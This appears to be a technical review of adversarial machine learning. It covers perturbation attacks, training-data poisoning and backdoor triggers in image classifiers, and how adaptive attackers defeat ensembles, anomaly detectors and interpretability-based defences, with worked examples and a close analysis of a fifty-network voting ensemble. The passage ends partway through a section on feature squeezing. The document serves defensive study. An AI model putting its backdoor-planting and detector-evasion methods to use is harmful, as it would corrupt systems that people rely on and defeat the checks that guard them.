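# Ensembles, anomaly detection and interpretability as defences against poisoned and perturbed inputs

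## Perturbed inputs, poisoned data and the three kinds of defence

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to withstand them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, before the current generation of neural networks, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email would get it past a filter and leave it readable. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides attacks by when they happen. An attacker can tamper with the data a model learns from during training, or with the inputs it receives once it is in use.

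Defenders have tried many methods, but three kinds recur: ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models; anomaly detectors, which flag anything that looks unusual; and interpretability tools, which are used to examine how a model reached its answer.

### Perturbed inputs

For example, a classifier that reads road signs might take as its input x a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. It outputs a probability for each kind of sign, and its answer is the sign with the highest probability. A loss function, ℓ, measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label y. For a photograph of a stop sign, the loss is near zero when the classifier assigns almost all the probability to "stop", and large when it assigns almost all of it to "speed limit". Training adjusts the classifier's weights w until the average loss over the training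 photographs is small.

This adjustment uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. An attacker can also compute a gradient for the input. It shows, for each of the 3,072 numbers in the photograph, whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the loss.

An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. To find one, the attacker runs the training problem backwards, holding the weights fixed and changing the picture:

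maximise ℓ(y, x + δ, w), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

The number ε limits how much each colour value may change. At ε = 0.03, the limit is 3% of the value's range, and a person looking at the photograph still reads "stop". Other bounds limit the total length of the change, or lead the attacker to make large changes to a few pixels.

Some arithmetic shows why so little can be enough. Suppose the slope at every colour value is 0.01 in size. Moving one value by 0.03 changes the loss by 0.0003, which is nothing. Moving all 3,072 values by 0.03, each in its harmful direction, raises the loss by about 0.92, and with the usual logarithmic loss that multiplies the probability of "stop" by 0.4. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel itself out and typically shift the loss by less than 0.02. (This treats the loss as a straight line near the photograph, which is only roughly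 true.)

The gradient changes as the picture changes, so the standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), works in small steps. It moves every value a little in its harmful direction, pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from its original, recomputes the gradient and repeats. For instance, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) run it for 50 steps and restart it five times in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

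Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack of bounded size. If the attack fails to find a harmful perturbation, the input counts as robust, even if a better search would have found one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the worst perturbation within the bound.

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can train a substitute and design an attack against that, which may also work on the original model. This is called transfer. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, found that transfer depends on how large the target's input gradients are, how closely they align with the substitute's, and how much the substitute's loss varies from one training run to another. Gradient alignment also matters for any defence that relies on several models failing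 in different ways.

### Poisoning, backdoors and layered attacks

Poisoning means corrupting a model by inserting or altering examples in its training data. The attacker does not need to alter the photograph that the classifier will later receive. Some poisoning makes the model worse at everything, which ordinary accuracy tests tend to reveal. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on only a few chosen inputs.

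A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. To plant one in the road-sign classifier, an attacker puts a small white square on some photographs of stop signs, labels them "speed limit", and adds them to the training set. The trained classifier reads ordinary stop signs correctly and passes its accuracy tests, but it reads a stop sign as "speed limit" when someone sticks a white square on it. Vassilev and colleagues credit a 2017 paper on image classifiers with the first such attack, BadNets. In later "clean-label" versions, the attacker leaves the labels correct, which usually takes more poisoned examples but requires less control over the data.

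Triggers and adversarial perturbations are both changes to an input. The attacker computes a perturbation from the model to exploit weaknesses the model already has. A trigger can be almost any pattern, and it works because the attacker taught the model to respond to it.

A layered attack combines two or more manipulations, such as a poisoned model and a perturbed input. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. An attacker can go further by poisoning the road-sign training data, perturbing the photograph, and tuning each manipulation to make the other more effective. A defender who checks only the training set, or only the incoming photographs, then examines only part of the attack.

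### Two meanings of superposition

Two quite different things go by the name "superposition" in this literature, and both bear on ensembles and interpretability.

Superimposed perturbations are an attack that alters an input by adding several adversarial perturbations to it, each made for a different model. For example, the attacker computes one pattern of changes that fools network A and another that fools network B, then adds both to the same photograph. Liang and Samavi (2020), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers*, tried sums of two and three such patterns against a voting ensemble because they suspected the sum might also fool networks it was not designed for.

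Feature superposition occurs when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that features share directions and interfere with each other. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as redness or an eight-sided outline. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network that stored five features in two dimensions, arranged like the points of a pentagon. It did so when each feature was absent from most inputs, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. Ordinary image classifiers are also short of dimensions. ResNet-18, which is widely used, chooses among 1,000 classes using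 512 internal dimensions.

Feature superposition is a property of networks that arises in ordinary training, without an adversary, but an adversary can exploit the interference it causes between features. Stevinson and colleagues show that superposition is sufficient, though not necessary, to make a network vulnerable to perturbations. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the possibility that it is the main cause of this vulnerability.

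### What each family of defence observes and assumes

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models or detectors into one decision. To classify road signs, for example, a defender could train five networks and take the majority answer. The defender looks only at the members' outputs and assumes that whatever fools one member will not affect most of the others. When that holds, the ensemble corrects the error without anyone having to detect the attack, and the car still receives "stop". *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2017), an early proposal, started from an older rule that members must be both accurate and diverse. A close vote can also serve as a warning. Liang and Samavi have their ensemble abstain, or alert the user, when a statistical test cannot separate the two leading classes. Against poisoning, a defender can train each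 member on a separate portion of the data, so that a few bad examples affect only a few members.

An anomaly detector flags inputs, training examples or internal activity unlike a trusted reference set. At deployment it rejects a flagged input or passes it to a person, but does not supply the right answer. Before training, the defender uses it to remove suspicious examples, which is called data sanitisation. Both uses assume that attacks look unusual by whatever measure the detector uses, which is true of crude attacks. Vassilev and colleagues report that sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a fairly large fraction of the training data than when the poisoning is stealthy. They also cite a proof by the computer scientist Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. Another group, which they also cite, showed that a backdoor cannot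 be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. For example, a white square that always accompanies "speed limit" is statistically like any other useful cue.

Interpretability tools inspect a model's reasons or its internal activity. Some map the parts of the photograph that most affected the answer, and others examine the activations directly. Using them as a defence assumes that an attack leaves a trace there even when the input looks ordinary and the output plausible. In the backdoored road-sign classifier, such a trace would be a map that highlights the white square and none of the letters S-T-O-P. These tools usually produce a warning for an analyst, but someone who has located a backdoor can also repair the model by removing neurons or retraining. These methods require internal parts with a readable meaning, and Elhage and colleagues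 observed that single neurons in large language models seldom correspond to clean features. More encouragingly, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons in these models are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to separate mixed features.

The three kinds of defence overlap, since an anomaly detector can run on activations and an ensemble can consist of detectors. How well established they are also depends on the attack. For perturbed inputs, Vassilev and colleagues name three classes of defence that have proved resilient: adversarial training (adding perturbed examples with correct labels to the training data), randomised smoothing (taking the most likely answer over many noisy copies of the input) and formal verification. Ordinary ensembles, anomaly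 detectors and interpretability tools are not on that list. However, the main defences they list against poisoning include sanitisation, model inspection and ensembles trained on partitioned data.

### Static and adaptive attackers

The NIST taxonomy distinguishes attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most send queries and read the answers. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the architecture but not the weights. Restricting attackers to black-box access gives a model only limited protection, because recent methods often find an adversarial perturbation in fewer than 1,000 queries.

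An attacker is adaptive if they know the defence and design the attack against it, and static if they don't know of the defence or don't adjust to it. Vassilev and colleagues include adaptive attacks in their definition of white-box attacks, but it helps to separate the two ideas because a test can be white-box towards the classifier and static towards the defence. This happens when a researcher computes perturbations from the classifier's exact gradients and only afterwards checks how many of them a detector catches.

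Defensive distillation, an early defence, shows why the difference matters. It involved training a second network at a high "temperature", a number that divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities. Attacks at the time followed the gradient of those probabilities. As Liang and Samavi explain, a high temperature shrank that gradient by the same factor, so the attacks had almost nothing to follow and failed. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then defeated the defence by aiming their attack at the raw scores, which the temperature does not affect. Distillation had blocked one way of finding harmful perturbations without removing them.

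A good result against a static attacker does not show that a defence is secure, because a static test uses attacks built for a different target. Once a detector is placed in front of the classifier, an attacker must fool the classifier and pass the detector at the same time, and the attacks in a static test are not designed to do both. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked good against weak attackers and failed against stronger ones. In two of the studies they cite, researchers bypassed ten detection methods and thirteen other defences.

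Biggio and Roli tell a similar story about spam. Spammers misspelled words that filters flagged, and in 2005 they began to put their text inside images. Filters began extracting text from images, so the spammers added noise to the images. Biggio and Roli call this a reactive arms race and want designers to simulate attacks before deployment.

Static results still provide some information because many real attackers are close to static. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of gradient calculations. A defence that stops only such attackers is worth having, provided nobody presents its success rate as a measure of security. Adaptive tests are also limited, because a failed attack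 may only mean that the researcher searched badly. Guaranteeing a limit on the damage requires a certificate, which is a proof that no attack below a stated size can change a given prediction.

### Shared misses and false alarms

A natural response to an imperfect detector is to add more detectors. If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

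Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the detectors' misses are independent. If 1% of attacks fall into a blind spot that all three detectors share, and their other misses are independent, the joint miss rate is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the figure from multiplication. Each detector still misses 10% of attacks overall, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the blind spot. With a shared blind spot of 5%, the joint miss rate is just over 5%. Similar detectors trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, for the same reason that Demontis and colleagues give for attacks transferring between classifiers, which is that the same perturbation works on both when their gradients align. Liang and Samavi assume independence when they multiply their networks' success probabilities, and they point out that an exact calculation would need the correlations between members.

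An adaptive attacker makes matters worse. The 10% miss rate is an average over some collection of attacks, but she searches for a perturbation within the size bound that all three detectors miss. If she finds one, the attack succeeds, however rare such perturbations are. Even an attacker who draws at random from that collection and faces independent detectors has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries, if nobody blocks her after the early failures.

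Adding detectors also has a price on the harmless side. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector wrongly flags. Suppose it is 1% for each of the three. The combined figures then depend on how many detectors must fire before the system raises an alarm (all of them assume independence):

| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
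| Any one detector fires | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| At least two fire | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three fire | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

The rule with the impressive 0.1% miss rate nearly triples the false alarms.

Those false alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose a single, much better detector catches 99% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs, so just under 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.01%. Under the "any one fires" rule, the three weaker detectors catch practically all of the 100 attacks but raise nearly 30,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 300 is real. An analyst who works through such a queue will soon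 stop looking closely. Vassilev and colleagues make the related point that anomaly detection in cybersecurity needs very low rates of both misses and false alarms.

The same detector looks far better on a training set where poison is common. If 1,000 of 100,000 training photographs carry the white square, the detector flags 990 of them and 990 clean ones, so half of its alarms are real. The defender can delete everything it flags and lose only 1% of the clean data. Ten poisoned photographs remain, and whether they are enough to plant the backdoor depends on the attack.

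## Fifty voting networks against perturbations added together

Liang and Samavi tested whether an attack that fools some members of an ensemble leaves most of the others right. They trained fifty image classifiers and attacked their vote, first with perturbations made for single members, then with perturbations added together.

Liang and Samavi used two standard sets of small images: MNIST, which contains greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The fifty networks shared one architecture but were trained at different temperatures, from 10 to 500 in steps of 10. Liang and Samavi reasoned that different temperatures would lead to different weights, so an attack on one network might fail on another. Each MNIST network also had its own 1,100 training images. Training sets that small gave poor accuracy on CIFAR-10, so all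 fifty CIFAR-10 networks were trained on the same 45,000 photographs. On unaltered images, the networks' average accuracy was 94% for MNIST and 72% for CIFAR-10.

### Noise and abstention

Whenever someone submits an image, the system adds a fresh random number to every pixel before passing the image to the networks. An attacker who improves a perturbation step by step, using the networks' raw scores as a guide, then gets a slightly different reading each time and can't easily tell whether the last step helped. Liang and Samavi decided against adding the noise to the scores themselves, because an attacker could repeat the query and average it away. (Averaging also works against noise on the input, if the attacker computes the gradient on enough noisy copies.)

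The ensemble also abstains when the vote is too close. Suppose 27 of the fifty networks read a digit as "3", 13 read it as "8", and the other ten scatter their votes among other digits. The test ignores those ten. If each of the remaining 40 votes were equally likely to go to "3" or "8", a split at least as lopsided as 27 to 13, in either direction, would occur 3.8% of the time. That is below the 5% threshold, so the ensemble answers "3". If one network switched from "3" to "8", making the split 26 to 14, the probability would rise to 8.1% and the ensemble would abstain.

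This test detects only disagreement between the networks. If they share a weakness, their votes are not independent coin tosses. If an attack turned 45 of the fifty networks to "8" and left five at "3", the ensemble would accept the wrong answer, because fair coins would give such a split only about four times in a billion.

### Adding the perturbations

Liang and Samavi computed each perturbation with the Carlini–Wagner attack. Unlike projected gradient descent, which works within a fixed limit, this attack looks for the shortest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label t:

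minimise c·‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t)

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation, L is a penalty that shrinks as the network's raw score for t rises relative to its other scores, and c sets the balance between the two.

They first tested whether perturbations computed for one network transfer to the whole ensemble. For 15 images, they computed a perturbation towards each of the nine wrong labels on each of the fifty networks, 6,750 in all, and tested each one on the ensemble. The vote was right on 90.5% of the attacked MNIST images and 89.3% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, so a perturbation for one network seldom made the vote wrong. Noise lowered these figures slightly, to 86.0% and 88.0%.

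Each superimposed perturbation adds to an image the two or three shortest of the fifty patterns available for that image and a wrong label. Pairs of patterns were tested on 30 images and triples on 20, which makes 270 and 180 tests. (The paper's set-up table swaps these totals, but the reported percentages fit only the totals given here.) Each cell below gives accuracy before and after the attack. The starting values differ between columns because the images differ.

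| | Two patterns added | Three patterns added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, average single network | 96.8% → 55.3% | 95.5% → 21.9% |
| MNIST, vote | 100% → 66.3% | 100% → 22.2% |
| MNIST, vote with noise | 100% → 94.1% | 100% → 72.2% |
| MNIST, vote with noise and abstention | 100% → 99.1% | 100% → 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10, average single network | 79.5% → 66.5% | 84.8% → 69.3% |
| CIFAR-10, vote | 90.0% → 85.9% | 95.0% → 88.9% |
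| CIFAR-10, vote with noise | 87.8% → 87.0% | 92.8% → 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10, vote with noise and abstention | 92.0% → 91.6% | 100% → 98.5% |

Three patterns added together defeated the plain vote on MNIST, and the ensemble gave the wrong label the attacker chose in 59.4% of those tests. On CIFAR-10 the plain vote lost only four to six points.

At least part of that gap probably comes from the size of the perturbations. Liang and Samavi measure a perturbation's length as a percentage of the image's length. Across all tests of the plain vote, their figures average 18% for pairs and 27% for triples on MNIST, but only about 4% for both on CIFAR-10. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the shortest perturbation that fools the network it targets, and there is little reason to expect a perturbation that only just crosses one network's boundary to cross another's. An attacker who could use larger perturbations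 on CIFAR-10 would have done so, which makes the failure of these small ones weak evidence that the CIFAR-10 ensemble is more robust.

The same arithmetic makes the benefit of noise look smaller. With noise, the average MNIST perturbation shrinks to 10% for pairs and 16% for triples, so the noisy ensemble faced different and weaker attacks than the plain one. Presumably the attack ran against the noisy networks, and lucky draws of the noise made some very short perturbations look successful. But an attacker who has the weights can compute the perturbations without noise and then send them to the noisy ensemble. Liang and Samavi report neither this test nor one in which the attacker averages over the noise.

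Abstention also makes the results look better, because the last row for each dataset counts only the images that the ensemble answered. Liang and Samavi give no abstention rate, but the unrounded accuracy for triples on MNIST, 83.471%, equals 101 out of 121, and no other fraction with a denominator of 180 or less matches it. The ensemble evidently answered 121 of the 180 attacked images and abstained on 59, about a third. Without abstention, the noisy vote had 130 right answers and 50 wrong ones. The test thus removed roughly 30 wrong answers and 29 right ones, and 20 wrong answers still had enough votes to pass.

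The attack in these experiments was also fairly limited. For each image and wrong label, fifty networks give 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples of patterns, and Liang and Samavi tried one pair and one triple, chosen for shortness. An attacker who knew that the system took a vote would more likely optimise a single perturbation against all fifty networks. The sample of 20 or 30 images was also small, even with nine tests on each image.

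One part of the defence holds whatever the attacker does, within a limit. Liang and Samavi adapted a certificate from randomised smoothing. Suppose that the vote comes out as "3" on at least a share p of all noisy copies of an image. Then "3" remains the most common answer under any perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations (2.33 for 99%). With their noise levels of 0.5 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10, and p at 99%, R is 1.16 and 0.07. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, a length of 0.07 moves each value by about a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The certificate covers the most common answer over many noisy copies, which Liang and Samavi estimated from 10,000 copies per image. It does not cover the single noisy vote whose accuracy appears in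 the table.

### When the members fail together

In the triple attack on MNIST, the average network was right 21.9% of the time and the vote of all fifty was right 22.2% of the time. If the networks had made their errors independently, with most of those errors on the attacker's chosen label, a majority would almost never have been correct. We would expect the vote to do about as well as a single network if the networks were succeeding and failing on the same images.

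*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about a majority vote among k models from a Rashomon set, the collection of all models of a given kind that perform almost as well as the best one. The theorems assume that k is odd, which rules out ties, and that an attack perturbs every input. They also assume that each model is wrong on a perturbed input with probability at most p, where p is below one half.

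If the models' errors are independent, the probability that the vote is wrong is at most

(2√(p(1 − p)))ᵏ

For 49 models that are each wrong 30% of the time, this comes to 1.4%, and it shrinks exponentially as k grows.

The other theorem drops independence and assumes only that the correlation between any two models' errors is at most ρ. The limit then becomes

p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / (p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ] + k(½ − p)²)

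For the same 49 models, a correlation of 0.1 raises the limit to 38%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 73%. Adding more models hardly helps, since at a correlation of 0.1 the limit stays above 34% no matter how many vote.

These are upper limits on the failure rate, and the one for correlated errors is loose. If all 49 models failed on the same inputs, the vote would be wrong 30% of the time, but the formula gives a limit of 84%. The formula still shows that correlation can cancel most of the benefit a defender hopes to get from using many models.

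Both theorems also assume a fixed attack. An attacker who targets the vote can try to push p above one half, where neither theorem applies, and in the triple attack on MNIST the average member was already wrong 78% of the time. Hsu and colleagues argue that attacking many diverse models at once takes a lot of computation, and that a perturbation that fools all of them may not exist. Their main experiments use small decision trees. When the attack targeted the best tree, the trees whose answers differed most from it held up best. The argument about computation is less convincing for neural networks, because adding up the gradients of fifty networks takes only about fifty times the computation of one, which is not much for images this small. Hsu and colleagues also found that disclosing more diverse models lets an outsider reconstruct the training data more accurately.

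For linear classifiers, which multiply each input value by a weight and add up the results, they can say exactly how far an attack transfers. Suppose that an attacker designs a perturbation of length η against one linear classifier. The perturbation then reduces the margin of any other linear classifier (how far its score lies on the correct side of the boundary) by

η · ‖w‖ · cos θ

where ‖w‖ is the length of the other classifier's list of weights and θ is the angle between the two lists. At 0 degrees the attack does its full harm, at 60 degrees half, and at 90 degrees none. In a linear classifier the weights are the gradient of the score with respect to the input, so this is the simplest case of the gradient alignment that Demontis and colleagues measured. It doesn't explain why separately trained networks should have aligned gradients in the first place.

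### Feature superposition as an explanation of transfer

One proposed explanation is feature superposition. Take a network that stores three features in two dimensions. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart, like three evenly spaced spokes. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, here −0.5. The network represents an image by adding up three arrows, each as long as its feature is strong. To recover a feature, it measures how far the total reaches along that feature's direction. If the strengths are a₁, a₂ and a₃, then

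readout of feature 1 = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

Suppose feature 1 is redness, and a stop sign has a₁ = 1 and the other two features absent. The readout for redness is 1. The other two readouts are −0.5, which the network can discard by treating negative values as zero. If an attacker raises each of the other features to 0.4, the readout for redness drops to 0.6, even though the sign is as red as before. If the attacker raises both to 1, the arrows cancel and the readout is zero. In three dimensions the directions could be perpendicular, and the readout for redness would stay at 1 in both cases.

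Large networks have many more features and smaller overlaps, and the harm there comes from many small shifts adding up. Suppose that 100 features each overlap by 0.1 with a target feature. Moving one of them by 0.01 shifts the target's readout by 0.001. Moving all of them by 0.01, each in the direction that adds to the shift, changes the readout by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1. This is ten times the shift from moving the target feature itself by 0.01.

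Ordinary images rarely cause this trouble because, as Gorton and Lewis explain, a network can learn a negative bias, a small constant that it subtracts from each readout so that minor interference falls below zero and disappears. In the example, a bias of 0.05 would remove the 0.001 from one stray feature and the 0.01 or so that a hundred shifts in random directions typically add up to, but not the attacker's 0.1. The account also fits the fact that most adversarial perturbations look like noise, because the features that the attacker moves are unrelated to the target except for the overlap.

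The attack can transfer between networks because it depends only on the overlaps. Rotating the three arrows together by any angle changes the network's weights but leaves every overlap at −0.5, so the same alteration to the image does the same harm. Stevinson and colleagues prove that if two networks map inputs linearly to their internal representations, and their feature directions differ only by a rotation or reflection, they have the same best attack. A perturbation made for one would work just as well on the other, even though a defender who compared their weights would think the networks diverse.

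The last step in the argument is that training data shape the overlaps. Features that often occur together would often interfere, so training tends to arrange them to keep that interference low. Networks trained on similar data should therefore arrive at similar arrangements.

### The evidence from toy networks and image classifiers

Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between superposition and adversarial examples in 2022, based on experiments with toy networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that as superposition formed, those networks became more than three times as vulnerable to perturbations at most a tenth as long as the average input.

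Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments with toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and are trained to reconstruct them. To control superposition, they varied how often each feature was present, since networks pack rare features more tightly. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the 2022 attack. A stronger, gradient-based attack produced the same trend, apart from a dip where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. They then ran the experiment in reverse by training new networks on an even mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. Many were more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so the pattern of overlaps probably matters as well as the amount.

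Real classifiers are harder to study because researchers cannot adjust the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis instead compared ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. They fitted sparse autoencoders to each network's activations and found that, at the same level of sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed the robust networks' activations more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Attacked images also activated more autoencoder features than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 features for clean images and 351 for images attacked with projected gradient descent.

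Stevinson and colleagues tested transfer directly. In their artificial task, each input contains some evidence for every class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. They can therefore check whether a perturbation has changed the true answer or only the network's. The network has to squeeze the classes through a smaller number of dimensions. From the overlaps between class directions, they calculated the perturbation that should best turn class j into class k:

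δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

E is the matrix that maps the input to the squeezed representation, and w_j and w_k are the network's readout directions for the two classes. The perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for ninety classes in thirty. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

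They then trained networks from different random starting weights and tested whether attacks on one network also worked on another, using 45 pairs for each kind of data. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, the networks learned different arrangements and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to appear in fixed pairs, 33% transferred. When the data linked all the classes in a ring, so that neighbours often appeared together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred.

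That is a problem for an ensemble whose members differ only in their starting weights, because photographs are full of regularities of this kind. Stevinson and colleagues tested this on vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer added before the final one. Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights developed similar overlaps between classes, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. The overlaps also predicted side effects of the attacks. For instance, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but fell to 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class.

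A network without a narrow layer can end up in a similar state. Weight decay, a routine training penalty on large weights, led the transformers to use fewer of their 384 dimensions. As the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to the fifty voting networks. Each had 200 or 256 units from which to separate ten classes, so the class directions did not have to overlap, although features in earlier layers may have overlapped. Liang and Samavi did not measure overlaps. A simple version of the account would predict more transfer between the CIFAR-10 networks, which were all trained on the same photographs, than between the MNIST networks, which were each trained on separate images. They found the opposite. The larger MNIST perturbations may explain this. Separate samples of handwritten digits may also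 have the same regularities, in which case dividing up the data would do little to make the networks different.

### How far the account reaches

Superposition is enough to make a toy network vulnerable, but other causes may explain most of the vulnerability in practice. In the vision transformers, widening the narrow layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between CIFAR-10 classes from 0.61 to 0.12, but Shi and colleagues note that robustness to adversarial attack stayed low and roughly flat. If overlap between classes were the main weakness, the wider networks should have been clearly harder to fool. Interference in earlier layers could still be responsible, but the experiment did not measure it.

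Ilyas and colleagues proposed a rival explanation in 2019 that also predicts transfer. They argued that networks rely on patterns in images that do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse, and that any two networks trained on the same data will pick up the same patterns. As evidence, they trained networks on attacked images with the attacker's wrong labels, and the networks then classified ordinary images correctly. Gorton and Lewis think superposition can explain this result too, if the perturbations contain interfering mixtures of features that are useful in themselves. Both explanations can be partly right. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same pattern may be fragile in one network and sturdy in another, depending on how its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the label.

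The ResNet-18 evidence also has a weakness, since reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of anything other than less superposition that would lower this error in robust networks. Shi and colleagues reply that nobody has tested for confounding causes. They also cite a conflicting result from Bereska and colleagues (2025), who estimated the effective number of features from how evenly activity spreads across an autoencoder. By that measure, adversarial training can increase the number of features when the task is simple and the network has spare capacity, but reduces it when the task is hard. Because the two proxies can move in opposite directions, they can't both track superposition well.

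In late 2026, several researchers questioned superposition itself, which had become a popular explanation of neurons that respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for that network, and blames its architecture and the weak tools of the time. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable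 and easy to summarise. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to a language model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Even if most neurons are this tidy, many of them act at once. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open language models need on each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. Google's largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

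These results remove one reason for believing in superposition, but they bear only indirectly on attacks. An attacker who exploits interference needs only features whose directions overlap, which is different from having neurons that respond to several features. Shi and colleagues point out that a network can store its features in perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons, so every neuron responds to several features but none of the features interfere. The language model Llama 3 8B passes information between its layers as 4,096 numbers and chooses its next token from more than 128,000, so the directions for those tokens have to overlap even if each neuron responds to only one feature. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, make the same point about features in general. Even with a perfect list of a model's features,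 those features would still pass through narrow shared channels, where unrelated features can affect one another.

The neuron findings matter more for the ResNet-18 evidence, which relies on sparse autoencoders. If the neurons of modern image classifiers are already as clean as Cammarata reports, robust networks may have lower reconstruction error for another reason, such as simpler activations. The evidence for superposition in real classifiers would then come mainly from the vision transformers.

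## Detectors of perturbed inputs, singly and in combination

Liang and Samavi's ensemble abstained when its fifty networks disagreed too much, so it was a simple detector as well as a classifier. Feature squeezing also checks for disagreement, but between the answers of a single network. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argue that the space of possible images is far larger than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker many opportunities to perturb an image. Their detector simplifies the image, runs the classifier again and compares the answers. The answers should barely change for an ordinary photograph. If the image has been attacked, simplifying it may destroy the perturbation, in which case the answers differ sharply.

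### Measuring the disagreement

Xu and colleagues simplify images in two ways. Colour reduction rounds every colour value to one of a few levels, which removes small changes spread over many pixels. With one bit per value, the only levels are 0 and 1, so a value of 0.1 that an attacker has raised to 0.4 still rounds to 0. Smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood. This removes large changes to a few pixels, such as a single white pixel in a black area.

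The classifier now gives three lists of probabilities, one for each version of the image. The distance between two lists is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, which can be anything from 0 to 2. The disagreement score is the largest of the three distances. Here are two invented attacks on a stop sign, with the probabilities for "stop", "speed limit" and "yield":

| Version of the image | Fragile attack | Sturdy attack |
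| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |
| Fewer colours | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 |
| Smoothed | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.12, 0.80, 0.08 |
| Disagreement score | 1.40 | 0.20 |

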